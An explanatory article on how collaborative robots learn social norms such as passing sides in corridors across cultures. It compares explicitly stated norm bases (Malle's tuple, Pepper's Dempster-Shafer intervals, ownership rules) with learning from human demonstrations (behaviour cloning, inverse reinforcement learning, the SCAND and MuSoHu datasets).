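# How collaborative robots learn social norms across cultures, and why unfamiliar human behaviour defeats them

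## Norms, cultures and unfamiliar people: what the robot must learn

A collaborative robot shares space or a task with people, whether in a factory, a hospital, a street or a home. Older industrial robots worked behind fences, and people switched them off before going inside. A collaborative robot works without a fence, and may hand parts to an assembly worker all day or only use the same corridor as everyone else. Laurel Riek, a roboticist writing in the *Proceedings of the 1st Workshop on Robotics Challenges and Vision (RCV2013)* (2013), noted that such a machine need not be sociable. A robot that empties the dishwasher may never exchange a word with anyone, but it works where people live, and they expect others to behave in certain ways around them. Many of these expectations are social norms, most of which are unwritten and vary by place and situation.

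A delivery robot and a person approach each other in a corridor just wide enough for two. Marpally, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *ACME* that people tend to keep to the right in the United States, Spain and Germany, and to the left in Singapore, Japan and India. They treat this difference as common knowledge and cite no study for it. If engineers had trained the robot in Michigan and a hospital in Singapore had bought it, the robot would move to its right and the person to her left. Because they face each other, this is the same side of the corridor, and they would meet head-on. She may also do something that no rule about sides covers, such as stopping, waving the robot on, or hurrying down the middle because the lift doors are closing.

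When two people walking towards each other step to the same side, they usually correct the mistake within a step or two. *Would You Mind Me if I Pass by You?* (2022) reports on 54 paired crossings, recorded while laboratory members played clerk and customer and passed each other repeatedly in the narrow aisles of a mock shop. The walkers usually stepped aside in good time. When both had chosen the same side, one of them stepped across again or, rarely, stopped and let the other through. A robot needs a similar way to recover from choosing the wrong side, as well as a good first guess.

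### Norms, conventions and contexts

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, an action in some context, where enough members of a community follow the instruction and demand that the others follow it too. This demand separates norms from habits. Queueing for coffee is a norm because the others in the queue expect it, whereas putting milk in the coffee is only a widespread preference, since nobody demands it. Values such as fairness differ from both because they cover many actions in many contexts.

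A convention is a norm that settles which of several equally good options everyone takes. For example, people passing in a corridor can keep left or right, provided they all choose the same side. A robot cannot work out the side from the corridor itself, so it has to learn it from the people there or from someone who knows them. But a norm such as not walking between two people in conversation has a reason behind it, so a designer could plausibly guess it even for a country with no data.

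*Metrics for Evaluating Social Conformity of Crowd Navigation Algorithms* (2022) describes the passing side as a norm of particular societies and scores a navigation program by how often it passes people on the left and on the right. Human walkers would not score very consistently on this measure. In *Experimental study on the evading behavior of individual pedestrians* (2019), between 53 and 63 per cent of participants turned left to avoid an obstacle in a corridor, so a robot that always predicted "left" would have been wrong more than a third of the time. The paper tentatively links the leftward turns to left-side driving and left-side passing in Japanese subway stations. However, each condition had only 32 walkers, and chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the largest one (20 to 12) about one time in five. The walkers also faced an obstacle rather than an oncoming person,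 who might bring out the convention more strongly.

The situation can also override the usual choice of side. *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?* (2025) reports an online survey about a slow cart moving among pedestrians. When everyone in a corridor was walking the same way, respondents in the pedestrian group preferred the cart on the left. In another scene, the cart came up behind a pedestrian who had other walkers on one side and pylons on the other. Most respondents who would have moved right to clear its path said they did not want to disturb the people on their left. Only one answer about that scene cited traffic rules.

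Context is the place, activity, roles and relationships that decide which norms apply. *The Social Context of Human-Robot Interactions* (Thompson, Candon and Vázquez, 2025) examined 58 robotics papers that made substantial use of the term "social context" and found that only four defined it. Two of those four defined it purely in terms of geometry, one as the positions and velocities of nearby agents and the other as the angle at which two agents approach each other. The paper's own model defines the social context of an interaction as the attributes of the agents, of their environments and of the associations between them that influence the interaction. In the corridor, the width of the passage, the person's hurry and the fact that she is a nurse on duty all belong to the context if they change what she or the robot does, and the colour of the walls presumably does not. Bystanders can also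 be part of the context. If two colleagues are working near an open door, the robot and the person it is guiding may both need to lower their voices. The context also changes as people come and go.

A culture is the set of norms, conventions and habits that a group shares and passes on to newcomers. Robotics researchers usually group people by country, partly because country is easy to record. But a hospital ward or a warehouse crew can have a culture too, and one person belongs to several groups at once.

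### Rude and dangerous

Norms are easy to confuse with safety rules because both often concern distance. Proxemics is the study of the distances people keep from one another and from robots. These norms depend on the people and the place, so a robot that stops half a metre behind a stranger is rude in an empty corridor but not in a full lift. If the robot is five centimetres away and still moving, it is dangerous. That danger depends on its mass, speed and braking, which are the same in Osaka and Madrid. A safety limit is a bound on speed, force or distance that the robot must obey regardless of what it has learned. Thompson and colleagues make the same distinction, classing safety constraints as hard constraints on a robot's behaviour and the norms of a location as soft ones.

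Meeting one standard does not guarantee the other. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a review, describes a robotic arm that adjusts its safety margin to its uncertainty about where a person's hand will go next. The method cut violations of the safety zone about tenfold, but the experimenters did not measure how safe people felt beside the arm. Enlarging the safety distance does not guarantee good manners either. Marpally and colleagues point out that a robot that keeps a fixed minimum distance from all pedestrians may behave well in a sparse hall but stop in a crowd because no permitted path remains, which roboticists call the "freezing robot" problem. A robot that stops in a busy hospital corridor obstructs people, who may well resent it.

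### Why norms are hard to learn

A robot in a corridor has none of the lane markings, traffic lights and right-of-way laws that guide self-driving cars. Malle and colleagues observe that signs stating norms are rare and that spoken instructions may be rarer still.

Existing guidance often fails to transfer from one setting to another. Malle and colleagues asked people to state the norms for everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, and 95 per cent of the prescriptions applied to only one scene. This work was preliminary, and the question may have inflated the figure, because someone looking at a picture of a library will mention silence before the many things people should do everywhere. But the same act can change its meaning with the setting. Riek's example is a scream, which is alarming from a person alone at home and ordinary at a sports match. People also agree less than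 the word "norm" suggests. Of the eight norms named most often for a scene, up to 94 per cent of respondents supported the first, and as few as 21 per cent supported the eighth.

Norms can also conflict. Suppose a robot is keeping right in a Madrid corridor when it meets two visitors talking on that side, while a trolley approaches on its left. If the robot keeps right, it must push between the visitors. If it moves left, it blocks the trolley, and if it waits, it holds up whoever is behind it. Every option breaks a norm, so a list of norms does not help unless it also records which ones people care about most. Malle and colleagues include this among several requirements for any machine representation of norms.

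The hardest problem for a learning system is probably that many norms are invisible while people obey them. A robot could watch a corridor for a month without seeing anyone cut between two people in conversation, and it could not tell from its recordings whether this was forbidden or nobody had wanted to do it. Praise does not help, because people don't praise each other for standing in line. Disapproval is far more informative, but the robot can learn from it only after it or someone else violates a norm, and Malle and colleagues add that people express disapproval less often in societies where compliance is high.

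### How people react when robots break norms

People react worse to a robot that offends them, and this effect has been measured, though more roughly than summaries usually suggest. Lawrence (2023), in *The Unspoken Rules of Engagement*, had 60 people play a scavenger hunt against Fetch, a wheeled, one-armed robot partly controlled by two hidden operators. The robot behaved properly with half of the players, but with the other half it rammed boxes marked "fragile", overran its turn, made a loud noise in a laboratory where players had been told to keep quiet, and finally stole a cup from the player's bin. These players reported less trust (12.6 against 14.7 on a scale from 5 to 25), more discomfort (14.8 against 11.6 on a scale from 6 to 30) and somewhat less enjoyment. Ratings of the robot's competence and warmth did not differ significantly between the two groups.

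The discomfort result is the firmest of these, since the differences in trust and enjoyment were only just statistically significant. The robot often won the game by misbehaving, but it usually lost when it behaved well. All the players believed their pay depended on the score, so annoyance at losing may explain some of the lost trust and enjoyment. The experiment also concerned theft and damage, which are very different from passing someone on the wrong side.

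In a second, much smaller experiment, reported in *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), a small humanoid deliberately broke people's trust. Their moral trust in it fell sharply, but their trust in its performance did not change significantly. Only 14 of the 24 participants had usable data, too few to show that performance trust was unharmed. Taken with Lawrence's result, this suggests that when a robot violates a norm, people doubt its character before its skill. The kind of violation also matters. *Oh F\*\*k! How Do People Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?* (2025) describes an earlier card-game study in which a robot's cheating and insults left lasting bad feeling, while its swearing amused people.

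Lawrence also reviewed 69 studies of norms in human-robot interaction, in work later published as *The Role of Social Norms in Human–Robot Interaction* (2025). Robots that followed norms generally earned better ratings, but there were exceptions. In one study, people found a robot less intrusive when it took a fixed position outside the queue for a lift, as a machine might, so human norms are not always right for a robot. Most of this evidence comes from questionnaires, and people's answers can differ from their behaviour. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* mentions a study in which a robot's failures lowered the trust that people reported without a corresponding change in how they spoke.

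People do not yet seem to have settled norms for robots on the street. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) describes a study in which researchers walked alongside delivery robots in crowded cities. Pedestrians consistently gave way, and the robots rarely moved first. People fiddled with the antennas, and some opened the food compartments of parked robots. They seemed to care more about their distance from other people than from the robots. These encounters are awkward training data because, if pedestrians step aside because the robot rarely does, a robot trained on recordings of them will learn to expect people to give way.

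### Behaviour outside the training data

To choose a path, a robot needs a human model, which is its internal prediction of what a person will do. In many systems, the human model takes sensor data, *o*, and assigns a probability, P(*m* | *o*), to each movement *m* that the person might make next. A planner then assigns a high penalty to the places where the person is likely to be and picks the route past them with the lowest total penalty. Early human models predicted that everyone would keep walking at the same speed in the same direction. When a person stops and waves the robot through, such a model treats her as a stationary obstacle, so the robot may wait for her while she waits for the robot.

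Newer models learn P(*m* | *o*) from recordings of pedestrians, and are only as broad as those recordings. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those in which it is used. It takes two forms, which need different remedies. In the first, *o* changes, as when a robot trained on data showing only students with backpacks encounters hospital beds and drip stands. In the second, *o* looks the same but the link between *o* and *m* changes. Pedestrians eight metres away look much the same in Michigan and Singapore, but those in Singapore step to the opposite side. The second form is more dangerous because nothing in the image is unusual, so the model can be wrong with full confidence. Marpally and colleagues, who compiled recordings from five countries, report that most prediction models are trained and tested on narrow data and generalise poorly across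 places, and that many studies still rely mainly on two small, predominantly outdoor sets of recordings.

Unseen behaviour is human behaviour that the robot's training data or human model does not cover. It can be unfamiliar in several ways. The culture may be new, as in Singapore, where most people will differ from the data in the same direction, so a single correction could fix much of the error. Or the context may be new within a familiar culture. The same nurses who keep right on an ordinary morning will run down the middle during an emergency, and even an accurate model of how people in their country usually move would not cover this.

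A robot may also meet an unfamiliar kind of person in a familiar culture and context. Someone with a white cane may follow the wall on the "wrong" side, and a wheelchair user may be unable to step aside. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) notes that accessibility concerns about delivery robots have already led to calls for more inclusive design. More data from the same city helps only if it includes enough such people, and averaging over the whole population will tend to obscure how they behave. Riek doubted that anyone could envision a general robot to help people with severe physical disabilities through their daily tasks, because the solution depends so closely on the person's changing needs and on the robot's body.

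Designers disagree about how much of the variation in norms comes from culture, and how much from the building, the crowd and the individual. They also disagree about whether a robot that coordinates smoothly with the people in its training data will do so with people it has never met, and about how far a robot may adapt to a person before this begins to weaken its safety limits.

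## The case for stating norms explicitly and teaching them

Suppose the Michigan robot's habit of moving right is stored somewhere among the millions of numbers in a neural network. To change it, the hospital in Singapore would need to make new recordings and retrain the network. If the engineers had written the habit down as a norm, a technician could replace "right" with "left" in a minute. Staff could also read the norms before the robot arrived and, after a complaint, find the one that caused it.

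Malle and colleagues also argue, in their 2019 paper on norm competence, that a system that only learns to act like the people around it can rank one action above the others but cannot give the reason. The reason may be a norm, a habit or convenience (people walk upright because of their anatomy, not because anyone demands it). The system cannot notice that two norms conflict, because it holds no norms. It may also confuse roles and, after watching a classroom, infer that the teacher was violating the pupils' norms. Malle and colleagues recommend a hybrid, in which designers supply a starting set of norms and the robot extends it through instruction, observation and people's reactions. This camp therefore accepts learning, provided that the robot learns norms it can state.

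### What a stated norm contains

An entry such as "be quiet" is too bare to act on. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, write their definition of a norm as a tuple, an ordered set of five items:

N = ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

S is the community, C the context and A the action. D_f is how strongly the community demands or forbids the action, on a scale from −1 (strictly forbidden) through 0 (optional) to +1 (strictly required). P is the extent to which people comply. P and D_f need separate entries because compliance and demand do not always match. The 2019 paper notes that people sometimes go on demanding a norm after compliance has begun to fall, and that they may comply widely with a weak norm because doing so benefits them. S makes the swap in Singapore possible, since the robot can hold two norms for the same corridor and use the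 local community's.

In the scheme Malle and colleagues set out in 2019, when a robot plans, a prescription creates a goal, a prohibition stops the robot from pursuing one, and a permission leaves its current goals unchanged. Comparing every possible action with every known norm would require too much computation, so the robot should activate only the norms for its current context.

The robot uses the force values to resolve conflicts between norms. In the Madrid corridor, for example, it is caught between two visitors in conversation, people behind it and an oncoming trolley. Suppose the hospital has taught it a force of −0.6 for pushing between people who are talking, −0.8 for blocking a trolley and −0.3 for holding others up. Waiting violates only the weakest of these norms, so the robot waits. If the person behind it belongs to an emergency team, a separate norm with a stronger force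 can reverse the decision. In their 2020 paper, Malle and colleagues put efficiency on the same scale, as a mild norm of perhaps 0.3, so that people can teach the robot how much delay to accept for the sake of politeness. The robot receives penalties for violations but no rewards for compliance, because otherwise it could collect endless rewards for all the prohibitions it was not breaking.

### Finding and teaching the first norms

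To find out what the norms are, the 2020 paper proposes asking the community where the robot will work, and it tries two ways of asking. In the first study, 80 online participants each saw four everyday scenes and had a minute per scene to type what people are supposed to do there, or what they are not allowed to do. The researchers took the ten most frequent prescriptions and the ten most frequent prohibitions for each of eight scenes. Prescriptions were again mostly specific to one scene (70 of 80), but only 37 of the 80 prohibitions were. This suggests that a robot entering an unfamiliar kind of room could reuse many of the prohibitions it had already learned, but would have to learn most of the prescriptions there.

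In the second study, 100 participants saw a scene and a series of candidate norms, half of them taken from other scenes, and answered yes or no to each. Nearly everyone accepted the prescriptions that belonged to the scene, but they also accepted about half of those that did not. People evidently say yes to norms they would not have raised themselves, which is a problem for any robot that learns by asking yes-or-no questions. Online volunteers are a poor substitute for the staff of a particular ward, and the paper recommends consulting training materials, hospital manuals and the people concerned as well.

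The answers form a starting norm base, which people then correct in a "norm learning game". For example, a teacher tells a nursing robot that it is at the front desk and must take Ms Jones her medication. The robot proposes a series of actions, and the teacher can correct its idea of where it is, add a missing norm or change the force of an existing one. If the robot plans to walk in because the door is open, the teacher can tell it to announce itself first. The game starts in text and moves to virtual reality, where a robot can break a prohibition without hurting anyone. The robot would go to work among people only after doing well there. The paper leaves a full test of the method to later work.

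### A robot that asks what it may do

Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, implemented part of the idea on a real robot. They drove Pepper, a wheeled humanoid, through ten places on a university campus: two each of bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens. The robot went through the same steps in each place.

1. Pepper turned its head from side to side for 20 seconds and recorded video.
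2. An image network, trained beforehand on photographs of places, converted each frame into a list of numbers.
3. The program compared these numbers with the averages it had stored for earlier places. If they were too far from all of them, it classed the place as unknown; otherwise it chose a category.
4. Pepper spoke its guess aloud, and the experimenter typed in the right answer. The program updated its averages and deleted the images.
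5. Pepper asked up to three yes-or-no questions, chosen at random, about which of six actions were permissible there. The actions included talking loudly, watching through its camera and moving around.

Pepper judged eight of the ten places correctly, including those it rightly reported as a new kind of place. It stored each answer as a norm with an interval [α, β]. The interval comes from Dempster-Shafer theory, a method of reasoning from incomplete evidence that can leave some belief uncommitted. α is the belief committed to a statement, and β is all the belief not committed against it. A robot that has heard nothing holds [0, 1], whereas one with good evidence that opinion divides evenly holds [0.5, 0.5]. A single probability could not distinguish these cases, because it would be 0.5 in both.

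Dempster's rule combines the evidence of independent informants. Suppose a robot wants to know whether it is obliged to announce itself before entering a patient's room. The first informant puts 0.7 on "obliged" and leaves 0.3 as "unknown". The second puts 0.6 on "obliged", 0.1 on "not obliged" and 0.3 on "unknown". The rule multiplies every pair of values:

| | Second: obliged (0.6) | Second: not obliged (0.1) | Second: unknown (0.3) |
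|---|---|---|---|
| **First: obliged (0.7)** | 0.42, obliged | 0.07, conflict | 0.21, obliged |
| **First: unknown (0.3)** | 0.18, obliged | 0.03, not obliged | 0.09, unknown |

The robot discards the conflicting 0.07 and divides the other values by the remaining 0.93. "Obliged" gets 0.81/0.93, or about 0.87, and "unknown" gets about 0.10. The interval for "obliged" therefore runs from 0.87 to 0.97, and the robot is more certain than either person was because the two largely agree.

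If the second informant comes from a community with the opposite norm, and puts 0.7 on "not obliged" and 0.3 on "unknown", the conflict rises to 0.49. "Obliged" and "not obliged" each get 0.21/0.51, and the interval becomes 0.41 to 0.59. The robot is undecided, although each informant was fairly sure of the norm at home. Asking more people makes this worse. With five such informants from each community, the interval shrinks to almost exactly 0.5, and an eleventh from either community would move it to about 0.77 in favour of that community's norm. The robot's behaviour would then depend on whom it met. To avoid this, the robot needs the S in Malle's tuple. It has to keep a separate tally for each community and know which one it is dealing with.

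Pepper's own intervals were cruder. A single answer made it completely certain, with an interval of [1, 1] for yes or [0, 0] for no. Dempster's rule cannot combine two contradictory certainties, because total conflict leads to division by zero. When one library forbade quiet talking and the next allowed it, Pepper's interval changed from [0, 0] to [0, 0.5]. Ayub and Wagner do not give the formula for this change. Read strictly, the new interval contains no evidence in favour of talking, so the second answer only made Pepper less certain of the first.

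Such contradictions were common. Pepper ended with intervals for 24 of the 30 combinations of place and action, and six of them recorded a disagreement. If it used all three questions at every stop, it repeated a question exactly six times and got a different answer each time. "Library" may be too broad a context, or people may disagree about libraries, and the interval cannot show which. The experimenter typed the answers, drawing on earlier studies of norms, rather than collecting them from library users. Ayub and Wagner left choosing actions with these norms to future work, so their experiment shows that a robot can collect norms by asking, but not that it behaves better afterwards.

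### Learning whose things are whose

Questions take time, and people often correct a robot without being asked. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, start with the example of a cleaning robot that reaches for a mug and hears "Don't, that's Casey's!" The speaker has told the robot that the mug is Casey's, that it must not pick the mug up, and that Casey's ownership is the reason. Their system stores the first as a probability that a given person owns a given object, the second in a database of what the robot may do with particular objects, and the third in a list of general rules.

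The rules use predicates, which are statements that can be true or false of an object, such as "owned by Casey" or "red". One rule is "forbid trash if ownedBy any", which means the robot may not throw away anything that somebody owns. If the robot estimates a 75 per cent chance that a wallet belongs to someone, the prohibition has a value of 0.75, and the robot does not throw the wallet away if this value exceeds a threshold set by the user.

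When a person forbids an action on one object and no existing rule explains why, the program starts with a rule that forbids the action in all cases. It then adds conditions so that the rule still covers the new case but as few permitted cases as possible. When a person allows something that a rule forbids, the program adds an exception to the rule. People can also state a rule directly, and the program narrows it if it conflicts with earlier examples. Tan and colleagues justify this narrowing by pointing to how people talk. Someone who shouts "Don't touch my stuff!" may well mean "while I'm using it", but almost never means that nobody's things may be touched.

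The system can also reason backwards, from a prohibition to an owner, using Bayes' rule:

P(owned | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owned) × P(owned) / P(forbidden)

Suppose a mug has only one possible owner, the robot puts the probability that she owns it at 0.4, and the robot's only rule forbids throwing away owned objects. If someone stops the robot from throwing the mug away, it concludes that the mug is certainly hers, because P(forbidden | owned) is 1 and P(forbidden) is 0.4. If another rule forbids throwing away red things and the mug is red, P(forbidden) was already 1, so the probability of ownership stays at 0.4. A surprising prohibition may also mean that the robot lacks a rule. The program looks for a new rule only if more than a tenth of the permissions it has received contradict its existing rules, and otherwise revises its beliefs about ownership. Tan and colleagues present this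 cut-off as a heuristic.

They tested the system in simulation, with 20 coloured blocks, three owners and three rules to learn. When the program received a permission for every block and knew all the owners, its rules predicted 99.5 per cent of permissions correctly. With permissions for a quarter of the blocks and uncertain ownership, this fell to 76 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for a program that assumed everything was allowed. The rules it learned from so little information often meant something quite different from the real ones, even when they predicted correctly. A person can still read and replace them, which is the advantage this camp claims. When the task was to throw away all the permitted blocks, the system made about six mistakes in 20, compared with 15 for the other program. The gain was smaller when the task was to collect blocks, from nearly nine mistakes to about six.

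The physical robot, a two-armed machine called Baxter, appeared only in a video demonstration. After a user told it "No Baxter, that's mine!", it left that user's other red objects alone. It later refused when a second user ordered it to throw away one of the first user's objects, but it complied once he claimed the object was exclusively his. Baxter had a norm about property but no norm for deciding whose claims to believe, and a dishonest colleague could exploit that gap. Malle and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that some people will teach a robot badly or try to corrupt it, and trusted the rest of the community to make up for them.

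### Taking norms to a new place

Norms that depend on each other should probably be stated together. Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019), in *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, group them into institutions, which combine roles, actions and objects with the norms that connect them. Their "Store" institution contains a buyer, goods and a place to pay. Its norms require the buyer to take the goods and to pay at the paying place, in that order. A separate mapping links these abstract terms to a particular robot and its surroundings. In training, the simulated robot Robby earns its main reward only when it has fulfilled all the norms.

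Robby learned to buy a battery and, after a change in the mapping, bought a drill without further training. Tomic and colleagues then moved the package to a simulated factory yard, where "goods" became a box on a conveyor belt and "pay" became leaving the box at a hatch. A different robot, using what Robby had learned, managed this in most attempts, while robots trained from scratch in the yard achieved almost nothing. Everything was simulated, and the actions were single steps, with no grasping. The robot also followed only one institution at a time, which Tomic and colleagues admit is limiting, because a shopper also has to avoid bumping into people.

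A robot that moves between cultures often needs to adjust a norm by degree. Two countries may both expect it to keep a medium distance in conversation, but differ on what counts as medium. Fuzzy logic suits such norms because it lets a distance count as partly "low" and partly "medium". Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad (2024), in *SONAR*, trace the use of fuzzy logic in culture-aware robots to CARESSES, a project of European and Japanese researchers. According to Hussain, Bhura and colleagues (2026), in *S.E.A.G.R*, CARESSES used a knowledge-based system to adapt a robot's speech and gestures to the cultural background of older people in care. They also cite a report that culturally competent robots improved engagement in care settings. Showing that cultural knowledge caused such an improvement would require comparing the robot with an identical one that lacked this knowledge.

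SONAR, a control program for social robots, was tested in a comparison of this kind, though not one about culture. Each of 25 adults at a Dutch university talked to two versions of Nao, a small humanoid robot. One version only answered with the output of a language model. The other also followed written norms, such as greeting a person who comes within social distance and lowering its voice when the conversation turns personal. If the participant put on a captain's hat, it saluted and used "Sir". Participants found this version more enjoyable and trusted it more. But it also asked unprompted questions and talked about objects the participant looked at, so the norms may explain only part of the difference.

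SONAR can also redefine "medium" by shifting and stretching the range towards the distances it has observed. The rule stays readable while its numbers change, and the same method could adapt a cultural default to one person. Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad switched this function off in the experiment with people and tested it only in simulation.

S.E.A.G.R., a greeting robot from 2026, uses a much simpler table. It scans a visitor's conference badge, looks up their nationality and selects a greeting: a bow for Japan, a namaste for India, an offered handshake for Germany. A visitor without a recognised badge gets a nod and a neutral greeting. The robot also makes its gestures smaller if a camera classifies the visitor's face as stressed. It never guesses nationality from appearance, which is sensible, but a badge does not show how its wearer wants a robot to greet them. Hussain and colleagues concede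 that a bow from a machine that looks nothing like a person may seem like parody, and suggest letting visitors choose a greeting when they register. They have built a prototype from a laptop, a camera and a few motors, but have not yet tested it with users.

### Rules without reasons, and lists without end

A common objection is that a rule can leave out the purpose of the norm. People keep quiet in a patient's room so that the patient can rest. A robot that has stored only "be quiet" will also stay silent when the patient asks it a question. The Store norms have the same weakness. They require the buyer to take the goods before paying, so a robot that paid first, as customers do at many coffee counters, would violate them even though the seller had lost nothing.

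In their 2020 paper, Malle and colleagues handle the patient's question by having the robot learn a further norm for a more specific context, that in a patient's room it should answer when the patient asks something. This works only for cases that somebody has noticed. They also see an advantage in the robot's ability to follow a norm without knowing what good it does. For example, it can announce itself politely without any model of the patient's feelings. But without such a model, it cannot tell when politeness has stopped helping, as when the patient has just fallen asleep.

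A better reply would be to give the robot some grasp of the benefits and drawbacks of actions. The 2019 paper points out that people infer norms partly from consequences. Everyone at an ice-cream stand would like to be served at once, so waiting patiently, which delays the person who waits and benefits the others, probably reflects a norm. To reason like this, a robot would have to work out what people want and compare what they did with what they could have done. In 2019, Malle and colleagues knew of no norm-learning algorithm that could do this. Until robots can, the best defence of written rules is that people can read them and spot any that no longer serve their purpose.

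The other objection is that no list of norms is ever complete. Tomic and colleagues ask whether people could identify a "critical mass" of norms that would ensure proper behaviour in all circumstances, and leave the question open. Proponents usually reply that the robot's job can be narrowed. A robot that clears tables in one cafeteria meets few contexts, and its makers can list most of them. Language models can now also generate norms for situations that nobody has listed.

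However long the list of norms, designers must decide what the robot does when no rule applies, and they disagree about this. Tan's robot may do anything that no rule forbids, which is convenient when it is tidying blocks but risky when it is around patients. S.E.A.G.R. falls back on the least intrusive greeting. Malle and colleagues would have the robot ask, which seems the safest choice when there is time. But Pepper needed about ten seconds for three questions, and a nurse running towards it from eight metres away would probably reach it before it had finished the first.

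## The case for learning norms from observed human behaviour

Many roboticists want robots to learn norms by observing people, because people follow many norms that they cannot state. A newly hired nurse, for example, would step aside for a colleague running towards her, as she had seen others do, but might be unable to explain afterwards how far she had moved or what had prompted her. Nguyen, Nazeri and colleagues (2023) note in *Toward Human-Like Social Robot Navigation* that walkers form lanes in crowds, show with their gaze and posture where they intend to go, and give way to people in a rush. Malle and colleagues asked participants to list the norms of everyday scenes. Someone asked to do this for a corridor would probably mention few of these behaviours, but a recording can capture all of them, along with their timing and distances.

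The argument also applies to a new country. An engineer who edits a written norm for Singapore must already know that people there keep left, and will change only that. Recordings from Singapore would also contain differences that nobody thought to look for.

### Copying actions and inferring costs

Imitation learning trains a robot to reproduce the actions recorded in human demonstrations. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, a person steers the robot with a joystick while the robot records its sensor readings and the person's commands. A neural network then learns to predict the commands from the readings, usually by minimising the average squared difference between the predicted commands and the person's. After training, the robot executes the commands the network predicts.

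This method can go wrong when demonstrators follow different conventions. If half of them pass an oncoming person on the left and half on the right, the command with the smallest squared error is the average of the two, which steers the robot straight at the person.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goals or costs that would explain the behaviour people demonstrate. The robot then plans its own path to keep those costs low. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) explain in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a robot that knows what people are trying to achieve can work out what to do in a new environment, which it could not do by copying their actions.

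A widely used version comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who wanted to predict the routes of taxi drivers. It gives each possible path ζ the probability

P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · f_ζ) / Z(θ)

Here f_ζ lists the path's features, such as its length, each added up along the whole path. θ contains one weight for each feature, and the weight is negative if people avoid that feature. Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results gives θ · f_ζ, the path's total reward. Because of the exponential, each extra point of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. Z(θ) is the sum of the exponentials for all possible paths, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

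Suppose a walker who meets someone in a corridor has three options. The weights are −1 for each extra metre walked and −0.8 for each second spent within a metre of the other person.

| Path | Extra metres | Seconds within a metre | Reward | exp(reward) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 0 | 3 | −2.4 | 0.09 | 11% |
| Small step aside | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.61 | 73% |
| Wide detour | 2 | 0 | −2.0 | 0.14 | 16% |

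To find the weights, the program compares the recorded paths with the model's predictions. Here the model predicts an average of 0.33 seconds of closeness per encounter (11 per cent of 3 seconds). If the recorded walkers average only 0.1 seconds, the program makes the weight on closeness more negative and compares again, repeating this until the averages match. Many probability distributions would match them, and Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the greatest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the averages allow, so that the model contains no preference beyond those the features require. Because every path keeps some probability, the model can also be fitted to demonstrators who sometimes walk or drive badly.

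Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The model's most likely route matched 79 per cent of the distance the drivers covered, compared with 72 per cent for a model that always predicted the fastest route. For people on foot, *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication* (2018) suggests features such as distance to others, heading and velocity. Somebody has to choose these features, and if none of them records that two people are talking, the program cannot learn that others avoid walking between them. Later versions replace the weighted sum with a neural network. One, in *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), learns from the geometry of the scene as well as from people's paths. Such networks need fewer hand-picked features, but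 people can no longer see what the model has learned by reading a short list of weights.

### SCAND and MuSoHu

Both methods need demonstrations, which used to be scarce. Karnan, Nair and colleagues (2022) report in *Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)* that an earlier project on inverse reinforcement learning for social navigation relied on about an hour of data. For SCAND, four people used joysticks to drive two robots, the four-legged Spot and the wheeled Jackal, around the University of Texas at Austin, including near the football stadium on two match days. They recorded 138 journeys totalling 8.7 hours. The driver always walked about two metres behind the robot, which may have affected how passers-by treated it.

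Karnan and colleagues trained a network on these journeys by behaviour cloning and compared it with move_base, a standard navigation program not designed to be considerate. Fourteen people either stood in Spot's path or walked towards the robot, then rated it from 1 to 5. The cloned version scored 4.39 for social compliance and 4.71 for how safe people felt, against 2.86 and 2.89 for move_base. These differences are large, but the test involved one person at a time, indoors. It shows that the robot had learned to go around a person considerately, but not that it had learned the norms of a crowd.

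A second network correctly identified which of two drivers was in control from ten-second stretches of data 74 per cent of the time. Karnan and colleagues conclude that there is more than one acceptable way to drive a robot through the same scene. The data included the joystick commands, so the network may have relied partly on how each driver handled the stick. But if driving styles do differ, a robot trained to copy them may learn an average that no driver would have chosen. Karnan and colleagues also warn that their recordings, all from one city, might teach a robot regional habits such as keeping right and overtaking on the left.

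A year later, Nguyen and colleagues collected a dataset, MuSoHu, without using a robot. Thirteen people wore a helmet fitted with a laser scanner, cameras and microphones, and walked about 100 kilometres in and around Washington DC over 20 hours. They often recorded the same route three times, walking casually, normally and in a rush, to capture how hurry changes people's speed and distance. A helmet costs less to deploy than a robot with an operator, and passers-by do not react to it as they would to a robot, though they may well stare. Nguyen and colleagues hoped that research groups in other countries would copy the helmet, so that robots could learn to pass close to people where contact is acceptable and keep their distance elsewhere. Marpally and colleagues have gone some way towards this with recordings from five countries.

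A person's path may be a poor guide for a robot with a different body. A person squeezing past someone can glance at them, turn sideways and apologise. A wheeled robot that copies only the path leaves the other person guessing what it will do. Nguyen and colleagues list this mismatch as a problem for future research. Their trial used a network trained on ten walks and showed only that two robots could avoid collisions.

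*MUSON* (2025), a dataset derived from MuSoHu, adds labels for the right action in each scene and the reasoning behind it. *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025), a survey, still finds no dataset that fully supports training a robot from start to finish by deep reinforcement learning (trial and error with a neural network). It describes the real recordings as too few and too uniform. Simulation could supply more practice, but Nguyen and colleagues point out that a realistic simulator needs a good model of how people interact, which roboticists are still trying to build.

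### One distance, two explanations

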